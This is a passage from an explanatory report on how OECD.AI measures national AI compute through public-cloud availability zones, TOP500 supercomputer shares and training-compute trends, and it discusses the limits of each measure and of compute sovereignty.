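# OECD.AI indicators of national AI compute: cloud availability, TOP500 shares and training-compute trends

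## What OECD.AI measures and where its compute data come from

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory is a public website where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes information and data about AI policy. The data include indicators of AI compute, meaning the hardware and software used to train and run AI systems. The OECD has drawn its compute figures from three kinds of source: surveys of the AI chips that cloud companies offer in each country, the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and estimates of the number of calculations used to train particular AI models. The OECD intends these figures to help governments judge whether they have enough computing power for their AI plans.

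The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation founded in 1961 to promote economic progress and world trade. In May 2019 its member countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD launched the Observatory in February 2020, at the first meeting of its network of AI experts, to help countries apply those principles. Since July 2024 the site has also served the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which now works jointly with the OECD and, by the OECD's count, has had 46 member countries since February 2026.

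### Data from partner institutions

Much of the data on OECD.AI comes from outside the OECD, including figures on jobs and skills from LinkedIn, on software development from GitHub, on research papers from OpenAlex and Scopus, and on the use of AI models from the model marketplace OpenRouter. The OECD says it aims to show metrics from "as many high quality sources and vantage points as possible" so that countries can compare their policies and monitor progress.

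The OECD acknowledges a drawback of that breadth on the data tab of its *AI Compute* page, where it warns that sources and methods may differ from those in its own research and that results may therefore vary. Definitions are also unsettled. The OECD argues that timely trends from partners can still be useful to policymakers if the methods are transparent. This seems reasonable, but a chart on OECD.AI does not have the standing of, say, a national accounts figure that statistical offices compile to a common standard. The distinction matters more now that the OECD (2026) has published the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of national AI capabilities that combines existing indicators from the site with newer ones.

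### The expert group and its blueprint

The OECD began its compute work with a task force, and in January 2021 it was recruiting members from chip makers, cloud companies, universities and consulting firms, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021). Karine Perset, who ran the Observatory, said some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". Jack Clark, formerly policy director at OpenAI, compared compute with electricity and oil, which would be hard to make policy about if nobody measured them.

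The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which met online every three to four weeks from April 2021. Its main product is the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). At publication the group had three co-chairs: Keith Strier of the chip designer NVIDIA, Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath of the UK government's Department of Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Employees of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel and IBM also contributed. Some of these companies sell what a government would buy if it learned it was short of compute, so they had a financial interest in the group's findings. But it would have been hard to do the work without them, because a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, and the OECD reports that some of them treat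 national figures on supply and demand as commercially sensitive.

The blueprint starts from the premise that, although many countries had national AI strategies, none had sufficient data on its AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. The OECD wanted to help governments work out how much AI compute their country has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. It raised these questions because it was worried about compute divides, which are gaps in access that can open between rich and poor countries or, within one country, between companies and universities.

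All three of the OECD's sources cover compute that exists or that developers have used. They provide little information about how much compute a country needs, which depends on what its government is trying to do. The OECD distinguishes "scaling up", investment in a few large systems that can train the most complex models, from "scaling out", investment in many smaller systems for teaching and ordinary research. Its examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where government-supported clusters are spread over several universities. A country that is scaling out could do badly on the TOP500 list and still have the compute its policy requires.

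The group also compiled an inventory of what others had measured. Its thirteen entries include Stanford University's AI Index, reports on data centres by the International Energy Agency, and several rankings of national readiness. Few measure AI compute separately. Two of the rankings, by Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights, used TOP500 data in their infrastructure scores, so their agreement with a TOP500 chart would only weakly confirm the chart.

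### What counts as AI compute, and as domestic

The expert group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it defined the term as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. The layers of a stack include processors, memory, storage, networking and the programs that make them work together. The OECD reserves "compute" on its own for general-purpose machines, which may or may not run AI workloads. National AI compute capacity is much broader, covering all the resources that can support the development and use of AI towards a country's policy goals.

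That last definition does not require the resources to be inside the country. Suppose a university in Nairobi rents chips in a Frankfurt data centre from an American company. One could credit the chips to Kenya, where the users are, to Germany, where the machines are, or to the United States, where the owner is. The OECD leaves policymakers to decide whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign company owns and operates it, or when it is located abroad. Supercomputers that several countries run together raise the same difficulty, as do partnerships that may not last. Global Government Forum cites the December 2020 agreement between Google Cloud and the Saudi state oil company Aramco, and notes that the task force would have to decide whether to count such arrangements.

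Even if the borders were settled, it would still be unclear how much of a country's computing is AI computing, since the same data centre can run a language model one day and a weather simulation the next. The blueprint gives two rough estimates of AI's share. Machine learning accounted for less than 15% of Google's total energy use over 2019–21. A large cloud provider, which the OECD does not name, estimated that AI made up 7–10% of its business customers' spending on compute, split almost evenly between training models and running them. Both figures predate the boom in generative AI, so they are weak evidence of the shares today. But they show why counting all data centres would have been a poor proxy for AI compute when the group was looking for one.

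### The 2022 survey

In March and April 2022 the group surveyed 118 people with some knowledge of AI compute. Of the 78 who answered a question about whether they or their organisation measured how much AI compute they had, 27% said they did, with metrics and tools in place. Another 22% used some metrics but not regularly, 31% did not measure it, and 20% did not know.

The 27% is about 21 people. The OECD calls the results preliminary, and the sample is too limited for firmer conclusions. The main text of the blueprint refers to 118 "complete" responses, but according to the annex, some people filled in only part of the questionnaire. Nearly two thirds of respondents came from organisations with more than 250 people. The United States and Canada accounted for 38% of respondents, Asia for 5% and Africa for 2%. Still, the survey went to people likely to know about the subject, and only about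 a quarter of those who answered reported regular measurement. If organisations do not know their own totals, a government cannot obtain a national total by asking them and adding up the replies. This is a good reason to use indicators based on public information, whatever their other faults.

### FLOP, FLOP/s, training and inference

The usual measures of compute count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the work that went into training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. The two are easy to confuse, and the OECD itself uses "FLOPS", which it spells out as operations per second, for both supercomputer speed and training work. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) is clearer, giving training compute in total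 petaFLOP, where one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations.

Take an invented machine that sustains one petaFLOP/s and needs ten days to train a model. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so the training compute is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 864,000 s = 8.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or 864,000 petaFLOP. A machine twice as fast would finish in five days, and the total would be the same.

Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to produce outputs, from data. Running the finished model is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, because training passes over the data many times and adjusts the weights as it goes, whereas inference applies fixed weights to a new input. The OECD points out that inference usually uses more compute than training over the life of a system, since developers train a model only a few times and users may run it constantly. If each answer from the invented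 model takes 10¹² FLOP, then 864 million answers use as much compute as the training did. At ten million answers a day, that takes about twelve weeks.

Training and inference can also happen in different places. Developers tend to train large models on big central machines, while some inference runs on phones. A country can therefore use AI heavily without hosting a machine that can train a large model, and a figure for training compute leaves out all of that use.

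### The three indicators side by side

The cloud indicator uses a method that Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues developed with the OECD and published in 2025 as *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. Its current unit is the availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud company's service area with one or more data centres. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a dense system of linear equations (Our World in Data, *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers*, 2025). For training compute, the OECD used a dataset that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022, which grew into the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

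| Indicator | Object of the count | Unit | Rule for assigning a country | Data source | Latest date confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud availability | Availability zones, graded by the best AI chip on offer | Number of zones, or share of a country's zones | Physical location of the zone | Public interfaces of seven cloud providers | Method note of the OECD online on 15 April 2026; partner still on its source list on 1 November 2026 |
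| TOP500 shares | Supercomputers on the list, or the sum of their top Linpack speeds | Number of machines, or trillions of FLOP/s | Site of the machine | TOP500, from voluntary submissions | List of November 2022, in the blueprint of the OECD |
| Training compute | Arithmetic that went into training milestone models | Total FLOP | None: the OECD's charts sort models by date and by sector | Sevilla and colleagues, later Epoch AI | Models up to 2022, in the blueprint of the OECD |

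The three units cannot be converted into one another. A zone with one advanced chip counts the same as a zone with ten thousand, a Linpack speed is a rate on one particular task, and a training total describes a model rather than a place. The training figures, as the OECD published them, are not national indicators. They show how demand for compute has grown, and a government can compare that growth with what it knows of its own supply.

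### What the site documents now

Only the cloud indicator has current documentation on OECD.AI. The OECD maintains a list of notes that it describes as a full and transparent account of the sources and methods behind its live charts. On 1 November 2026, the only entry under AI compute was "Oxford Innovation", evidently Oxford University Innovation, the University of Oxford company with which the OECD developed the cloud method. There was no note for the TOP500 or Epoch AI. The overview on the OECD's *AI Compute* page, as it stood on 4 September 2026, also describes only the cloud method, as does an older version of the page titled *AI Compute and the Environment*.

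This documentation does not establish whether the data tab still shows charts based on the TOP500 or on Epoch AI's data. On 4 September 2026 the tab's text contained only the general warning about methods and named no chart or partner. The OECD promises notes for all its live charts, so the lack of notes for these two sources is some evidence that the tab no longer uses them, but a chart can stay up after its notes are removed. In January 2026 the OECD's *Live data* page also carried a notice that the section was under revision and might not reflect the most recent data. It is safest to treat the TOP500 and training-compute figures as those of the 2023 blueprint, with the dates in the table.

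The September 2026 overview of the cloud data still describes counting cloud regions, the larger areas into which providers divide their services, but the OECD's method note had already switched to availability zones by April. One region can contain several zones, so anyone using a number from the site needs to check whether it refers to regions or zones.

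## Counting where public clouds offer AI chips

The OECD's cloud count began with regions. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a working paper from October 2025, Lehdonvirta, Wu and their co-authors count only public clouds, meaning computing services that anyone can rent on demand. "Public" here does not refer to government. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins compare it to the "public" in "public house" in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024).

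Governments and private companies also run AI chips in supercomputing centres and in clusters closed to outsiders. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a summary of the working paper, explains that the count covers public clouds because small firms, universities and public agencies can all use them, and because much of generative AI depends on them. Public clouds are also easier to count, because cloud companies have to tell customers what they sell and where, whereas owners of private clusters don't have to disclose what they have.

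The paper gives three reasons why a chip's location matters, even though customers can rent chips in other countries. Distance adds delay, which matters for real-time applications; data centres can bring jobs and investment; and a government can more easily enforce its rules on machines inside its borders. The argument about delay applies much more to running models than to training them, because starting a fraction of a second late makes no practical difference to a training run that lasts for weeks.

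The count covers the cloud regions of nine companies that together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. The companies' websites and customer interfaces show which AI chips each region offers, and the regions are then added up by country. This method is cheap and anyone can check the result, but it shows only whether each type of chip is available in a region.

### The 2023 pilot

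A smaller trial count in October 2023 covered six companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They had 187 regions in 39 economies, including 101 in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had chips fit for training advanced models, and four more had chips fit only for running them.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues published the pilot data by country, so readers can rebuild the OECD's totals. Thirteen countries had at least one region offering NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020, or its 2023 successor, the H100: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey had only the V100, a chip from 2017. The OECD had 38 members at the time. Of the other 21, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain had cloud regions without any of these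 chips, and 16 had no region from any of the six companies.

The number 101 comes up twice in the data, which invites mistakes. It is the number of regions in OECD countries, with or without AI chips, and by coincidence it is also the number of regions worldwide that had at least one of the chips. A selection of countries gives an idea of the spread:

| Country | All regions | With any of the chips | With V100 | With A100 | With H100 |
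|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ireland | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, but most of them offered the older V100 and none offered the H100, which US export controls kept out of the country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into a "Compute North" (the United States, China and 15 others), where clouds offer A100s or H100s; a "Compute South" of 13 countries, where they offer only V100s; and a "Compute Desert", where they offer none of these chips.

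These labels are a little too strong for the data. Finland falls in the Desert, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The pilot also left out Google's own AI chips (TPUs), for what the authors call logistical reasons.

The pilot also does not include the number of chips in each region. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten specialists, three of them at large cloud companies, but none would or could give a figure. The interviewees agreed that American regions probably held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the researchers expect that counting chips would show wider gaps. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of a small group whom the researchers found through their own professional networks.

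### How the automated version works

On OECD.AI, software now does the collecting, and the unit is the availability zone. The OECD describes the procedure in its method note:

1. A program queries each provider's API, an interface that lets software request information, for a list of its regions and zones. Some providers require an account, but the OECD uses no privileged access.
2. For every zone, the program retrieves the types of machine on offer, including the model of any AI chip.
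3. The OECD puts each chip model in one of four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adjust a model that someone has already trained) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI.
4. Each zone takes the tier of the best chip it offers. Zones without any GPU go into a separate category.
5. The OECD adds up the zones of all providers in a country and calculates shares:

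share of tier *t* = zones in tier *t* ÷ all zones in the country.

Suppose country A has three zones, one of them in tier 1, and country B has 30 zones, ten of them in tier 1. A chart of shares would show both countries at 33%, although B has ten times as many zones where a customer can rent a top-tier chip. Zone counts don't show which country has more chips either. If A's one tier-1 zone held 20,000 chips and each of B's ten held 200, A would have 20,000 and B would have 2,000, but querying the providers' interfaces would not reveal this.

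In the pilot data, for example, the A100 was available in two of Ireland's three regions and 18 of America's 27, which is two thirds in both countries.

A share can also fall without any change in a country's AI compute. If cloud companies open two ordinary zones in country A for web hosting, its tier 1 share drops from 33% to 20%, even though it has the same AI chips as before. The number of zones is more useful for most purposes and should always be reported with the share.

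The automated version covers seven providers: Google, Microsoft, AWS, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European company Exoscale. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. The figure of 70% of world spending refers to the working paper's nine companies, so it does not apply to these seven. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the nine companies in a related census by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. Three of those companies, Huawei, Germany's Hetzner and France's OVHcloud, are missing from the OECD's automated data, so OECD.AI will understate the availability of AI chips in a country that relies on one of them.

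The OECD also advises caution when comparing versions of the data. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s. In the later census that ITPro describes, Brazil was the only country in South America with any public cloud AI compute. A country can disappear from the count because a provider has withdrawn old machines or because researchers have adopted a stricter definition of an AI chip, and the totals do not show which happened.

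### What the top tier contains

The OECD bases its tiers on each chip's documented capabilities and on expert advice, and it states no numerical threshold. The resulting top tier is very wide and includes both NVIDIA's A40, from 2020, and its B300, from 2025. A zone's classification would not change if a provider replaced every A40 in it with a B300. But adding one A40 machine to a zone full of T4s, which are in tier 3, would move the whole zone to tier 1.

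Tier 1 also does not mean that a customer could train a leading model there. Training one takes hundreds or thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the OECD's classification does not consider cluster size. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that some regions have so few chips that only a few customers can use them, or only models of limited size can be trained in a reasonable time.

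The OECD's list also seems to contain an error. Google's TPU v3 appears in tier 1 and again in a lower tier, apparently tier 2. The list includes the v5, v6 and v7 generations but no v4, so one of the two entries may have been meant for the v4. The error affects only zones where the TPU v3 is the best chip available, but it determines whether the OECD records those zones as fit for training.

The OECD could narrow the tier without collecting new data, because it already counts the zones that offer each chip model. A government that wants to know whether its companies can rent recent hardware at home should ask for the number of zones that offer H100s, H200s, B200s or B300s instead of using the tier.

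### From location to sovereignty

Many governments want "compute sovereignty", and a map of cloud zones seems to show which countries have it. The argument is that every state can enforce its laws on its own territory, and data centres are large and hard to hide. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a government with training chips on its soil could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts. A government with only older chips could still control which AI systems run locally, but it would have less influence over how developers build them.

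Regardless of who owns the chips, a developer who dislikes the audit may be able to train the model in another country. The same researchers found that developers could usually send training work to American regions without much loss of performance. Jurisdiction therefore gives a government most leverage over work that has to stay in the country, for instance because the data may not leave it or because users need quick answers.

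Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), distinguish three levels of AI compute sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centre owners come from, and which country the chip sellers come from. A country can do well at one level and badly at another.

A census of nine public cloud providers found 225 cloud regions, according to ITPro. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27, so by location alone the EU looks on a par with both.

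The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* (2025) reports that American companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Even if all six European-run regions were in the EU, foreign companies would have run the other 21 of its 27. American companies ran at least 61 regions abroad, since the United States had only 26 at home. If sovereignty requires both a domestic location and a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. However, these counts come from a census of large providers, which will miss smaller local ones.

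Ownership matters because some laws follow the company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the data are stored. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, including abroad. A zone that an American company runs in Dublin is therefore subject to both Irish and American law. However, the CLOUD Act covers access to data and does not by itself let the US government decide who may use the chips there.

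In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) criticise location-based counts for treating location as control. They include the count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who had already named the nationality of providers as a gap in their study. Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them. Weighted by investment, the share was 48%, and for projects with a reported AI purpose it was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% by value and domestic companies 11%.

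These figures are rough. The researchers found projects by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", so the sample is not random, and they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value is about three quarters. The true share could be quite different, but the difference would have to be very large before a project's location reliably indicated who controls it.

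Almost every country relies on foreign vendors for AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford research, attributes more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators to American chipmakers, and only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. Relying on a vendor differs from relying on a cloud operator, because an export ban stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running, whereas an operator can cut off a customer immediately.

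One project in Abu Dhabi is Emirati at some levels and American at others. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by an American think tank, lists a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" there with more than 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The cloud is on Emirati soil and the Emirati company G42 supplies the underlying infrastructure, but the cloud operator, Oracle, and the chipmaker, NVIDIA, are both American. The project is meant to keep government data inside the emirate, and it may well do so, but a US warrant could still reach the data. The OECD's cloud count would also leave the project out, because Oracle is not yet among the seven providers it covers. CNAS finds NVIDIA's chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks and concludes that national data centres move a country's dependence from one part of the American industry to another.

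The OECD's indicator supports claims only about the territory where public clouds offer AI chips. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, a trade-press article, summarizes the OECD's findings as "Compute equals capability", which the data don't support. The OECD's program already records the provider and chip model for every zone, so the OECD could easily improve the indicator by also publishing the zones sorted by the nationality of the operator and of the chip designer.

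### The case for renting abroad

A low count may also reflect a sensible decision. The OECD's summary of the working paper describes access to offshore compute, through regional partnerships, as one possible national strategy. The World Bank's *Compute* (2025) argues on economic grounds that computing power is easy to trade across borders, while a domestic data centre needs cheap and reliable electricity, good connections, skilled staff and enough local demand to keep it busy. Without these, a country may end up with an expensive data centre full of idle chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each at the time.

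Two American research centres that work on security policy reach similar conclusions. CSET, at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. This advice may be sound, but it also suits American cloud companies. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports.

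Renting chips has its own drawbacks. The World Bank quotes an AWS price of $98 an hour for a virtual machine with NVIDIA's H100, and The Decoder describes Kenyan start-ups that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. A country that depends on foreign data centres also exposes its citizens' data to foreign law. Estonia partly avoids this by keeping backups of its most important records on its own hardware in a Luxembourg data centre, which has the same rights as an embassy under a 2017 agreement. A similar arrangement would be much harder to make for chips that a start-up rents by the hour from an American company.

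Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies and spreads them over several suppliers and allies. A government that followed this advice would want to know how many foreign providers its researchers can use, at what price, and how easily they could switch. The OECD's zone count measures none of these. If a country chooses to rent compute from abroad, a zero in the count reflects that choice.

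### The cloud data in the OECD.AI Index

The count matters more if it feeds into a ranking. In February 2026, the OECD published the technical paper on its OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators to compare how OECD members carry out its AI Recommendation. The Index follows the Recommendation's five policy areas, from research investment to international co-operation.

The cloud count is probably the Index's measure of compute. According to its abstract, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* contributes data to the Index, which reuses existing OECD.AI indicators. This is an inference, so the technical paper's indicator list takes precedence over it.

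The compute indicator probably has a small weight in the Index. If all 28 indicators counted equally, each would make up 3.6% of the total. If the five policy areas counted equally and compute were one of four indicators in its area, it would make up 5%. These are illustrations, not the OECD's weights, but under any similar scheme a country could rank high with hardly any compute, so a high Index score is poor evidence of computing capacity.

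The treatment of missing data could also distort the Index. The OECD fills gaps by imputation, which means estimating a missing value from other information. A country with no cloud zones has a zone count of zero, but its share of zones in tier 1 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In the 2023 pilot, 16 OECD members would have been in this position. If the Index used shares and treated the undefined ones as missing, a country with no cloud zones could receive an estimate based on better-equipped countries and score above a country that has zones but no AI chips. Counting zones, or setting the undefined shares to zero, would avoid this. Anyone who uses the Index as evidence about compute should check which method the OECD chose.

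## Country shares of the TOP500 supercomputer list

The cloud count leaves out supercomputers that governments, universities and companies run for their own use. Many of these machines are on the TOP500 list, which its organisers publish every June and November. In its 2023 blueprint, the OECD used the list to compare countries by the number of machines they host and by their combined speed, and a different country ranked first on each measure.

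### How a machine gets on the list

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. To enter, a machine has to run Linpack, which solves *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns in 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about 16 significant digits. The calculation takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations on any machine, so dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed. The highest speed a machine achieves is its Rmax.

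The current leader is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. According to the June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, it solved a system of 37,647,359 equations at 2.198 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The arithmetic is

⅔ × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10²² FLOP

3.56 × 10²² FLOP ÷ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 16,200 seconds,

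or about four and a half hours.

The file also gives each machine's theoretical peak, called Rpeak, which assumes that every processor core does useful arithmetic on every clock tick. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second, so its peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s assumes 128 operations per core per tick. No machine reaches its peak, because processors spend time waiting for data. LineShine achieved 80% of its peak on Linpack, while El Capitan, an American machine in second place, achieved 64%. El Capitan has the higher peak, at 2.821 exaFLOP/s, so it would lead a ranking by Rpeak.

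Performance totals for the TOP500 list depend on the measure used. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, put the combined performance of the November 2025 list at 22.16 exaFLOP/s, apparently using peak speeds. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives a combined Rmax of 14.99 exaFLOP/s.

### The OECD's two shares

The formulas for a country's share are

share by number = the country's machines on the list ÷ 500

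share by performance = sum of Rmax for the country's machines ÷ sum of Rmax for all 500.

The OECD calculated both shares from the November 2022 list, which had machines from 34 economies. The last column below is each country's share of total performance divided by its share of machines, which shows how the performance of its average machine compared with the average for the whole list.

| Country | Machines | Share by number | Share by performance | Average speed (list = 1) |
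|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% | 0.3 |
| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% | 1.7 |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% | 2.1 |

China had the most machines on the list but ranked third by total performance, because the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. The United States had five of the ten fastest machines, including Frontier, then the fastest. Japan had only 31 machines, but one of them, Fugaku, supplied most of the country's total performance.

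In notes beneath the two charts, the OECD warned that submissions are voluntary, that a count gives fast and slow machines equal weight, and that the list does not identify capacity specialised for AI. It called the count "illustrative only" and described the performance chart as a preliminary proxy for national capacity. Later users who leave out these notes are making a stronger claim than the OECD did.

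### The November 2026 list

The United States has 163 machines on the newest list and China has 18, which puts China seventh, according to *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). Their shares by number of machines are therefore 32.6% and 3.6%.

For performance, the published results give a minimum for each country. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports a combined Rmax of 19.57 exaFLOP/s and a speed of 2.857 petaFLOP/s for the machine in 500th place. China has LineShine and 17 others, each at least as fast as the machine in last place:

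(2,198 + 17 × 2.857) ÷ 19,570 = 11.5%.

The same method gives the United States a share of at least 27.6%. This figure uses the actual results of its four machines in the top ten and of Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and assumes the minimum performance for the other 158. The true US share is probably much higher, since many of those 158 are far above the minimum. The US share was 48.4% in June 2025. China's share is probably close to its lower bound. If all 17 of its other machines ran at 22 petaFLOP/s, roughly the speed needed for the top 100, its share would be only 13%.

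The United States is certainly ahead of China in total performance. For China to match even the minimum US total, its 17 smaller machines would have to average 189 petaFLOP/s, enough to place a typical one among the world's twenty fastest. TOP500 (2026) reports no other large system from China.

In 2022, China's share of the computers on the TOP500 list was three times its share of the list's total performance. Its performance share is now the larger of the two, at more than three times its share of computers, and almost all of that performance comes from one computer.

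### Linpack and AI work

Linpack is a poor guide to AI performance because it requires 64-bit arithmetic, which is precise to about 16 significant digits. Training a neural network rarely needs that much precision, so developers save time and memory by using 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. AI chips have special circuits for this lower-precision arithmetic, but Linpack does not use them.

The Shenzhen centre built LineShine from Chinese processors, without GPUs or other accelerators, after US export controls cut off American GPUs. It is 21% faster than El Capitan on Linpack. A related test, HPL-MxP, does most of the calculation at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine entered the HPL-MxP ranking in fourth place with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that El Capitan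 leads with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, ahead of two other American machines. With lower precision, LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast as it does on Linpack, and El Capitan more than nine times as fast.

Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's first place reflected Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI. LineShine's fourth place on the mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, supports this view, although fourth in the world is still a high rank. HPL-MxP is closer to AI training than the TOP500 benchmark is, but it remains an approximation because it also tests equation solving.

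### Machines that never enter

The larger problem is that most AI computing is not on the list. AI companies have little reason to take a cluster out of service for several hours to run the required benchmark, which their customers do not care about.

Microsoft is an exception. Its machine Eagle, with 14,400 NVIDIA H100 chips, reached 561 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, or about 39 teraFLOP/s per chip (39 × 10¹² operations per second). At that rate, the combined performance of all 500 machines equals that of about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI compute is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would put the whole TOP500 at about 3% of the total. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's equivalents are based on AI performance and the ratio of 64-bit to low-precision speed varies between chips, but a more careful conversion would be unlikely to close such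 a large gap.

xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in March 2025. If it ran Linpack as efficiently as Eagle, it would score about 7.8 exaFLOP/s, 3.5 times LineShine's result. Adding this one American machine to the November 2026 list would cut China's minimum share from 11.5% to 8.2%.

The companies that do submit are not necessarily AI companies. Eni, an Italian oil and gas group, owns two of the ten fastest machines on the list, and these alone give Italy 5.4% of the total. An Italian start-up could train a language model on them only if Eni gave it access.

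The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new machines, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and combined performance grew by just 4.4% in six months. The list's organisers attribute this to new hardware going into large AI clusters.

The list also leaves out Chinese machines. China had 227 machines on it in November 2019, according to CDRinfo, compared with 162 three years later and 18 now. TechSpot (2026) reports that China stopped submitting its most capable systems as relations with the United States worsened, and that it has been largely absent from the list since 2023. The Next Platform names Chinese national laboratories and the American National Center for Supercomputing Applications among the institutions whose machines never appear.

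Old machines also drop off as the entry speed rises. *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, found that half of the machines that left the list in November were in China and that most of those that left used Intel processors from 2017 to 2019. Machines that leave the list may still be running. China still had 30 machines on the list in June 2026, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). A chart of machine counts would show Chinese supercomputing falling by 89% since 2022, although the main change is in what China reports.

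### Hosts, users and sums

The TOP500 assigns each machine to the country where it is located. Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, points out that this matters most in Europe, where many countries jointly fund the machines of the EuroHPC partnership. LUMI's 380 petaFLOP/s count entirely towards Finland, although researchers in other countries also use the machine. Similarly, a machine in Buffalo, New York, counts as American although Core42, an Emirati company, owns it.

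Adding up Rmax also equates several smaller machines with one large one. Lux runs at 221 petaFLOP/s, so ten machines like it would together score slightly more than LineShine. The OECD warns that the two would not be equivalent, because a workload cannot run across several supercomputers. Ten machines could serve ten research groups at once, but none could finish a single large job as quickly as LineShine.

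This warning may be becoming less important for AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect companies to spread training runs over several sites as electricity becomes scarce at individual sites. But that requires fast links and purpose-built software, which a country's unrelated university machines are unlikely to have.

### A count of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the best available check on the TOP500 shares. Instead of relying on submissions, Pilz and colleagues searched for AI machines using automated web searches, company announcements, existing lists and Epoch AI's records of the machines used for notable models. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The search found 501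 such systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones.

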